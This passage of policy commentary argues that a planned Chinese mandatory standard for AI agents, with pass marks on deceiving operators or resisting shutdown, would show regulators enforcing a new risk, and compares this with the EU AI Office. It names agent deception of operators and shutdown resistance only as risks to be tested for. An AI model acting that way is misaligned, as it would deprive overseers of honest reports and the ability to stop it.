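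China's planned mandatory standard for agents could refute the claim about enforcement. Rules on cyberattacks wouldn't count, because the CAC, China's internet regulator, is already responsible for computer security. But if companies can't launch agents without meeting strict pass marks on deceiving operators or resisting shutdown, China will be enforcing a risk from the shared list that the CAC had no history of policing. The European equivalent would be the AI Office regularly restricting models over loss of control while leaving copyright and discrimination to voluntary promises.
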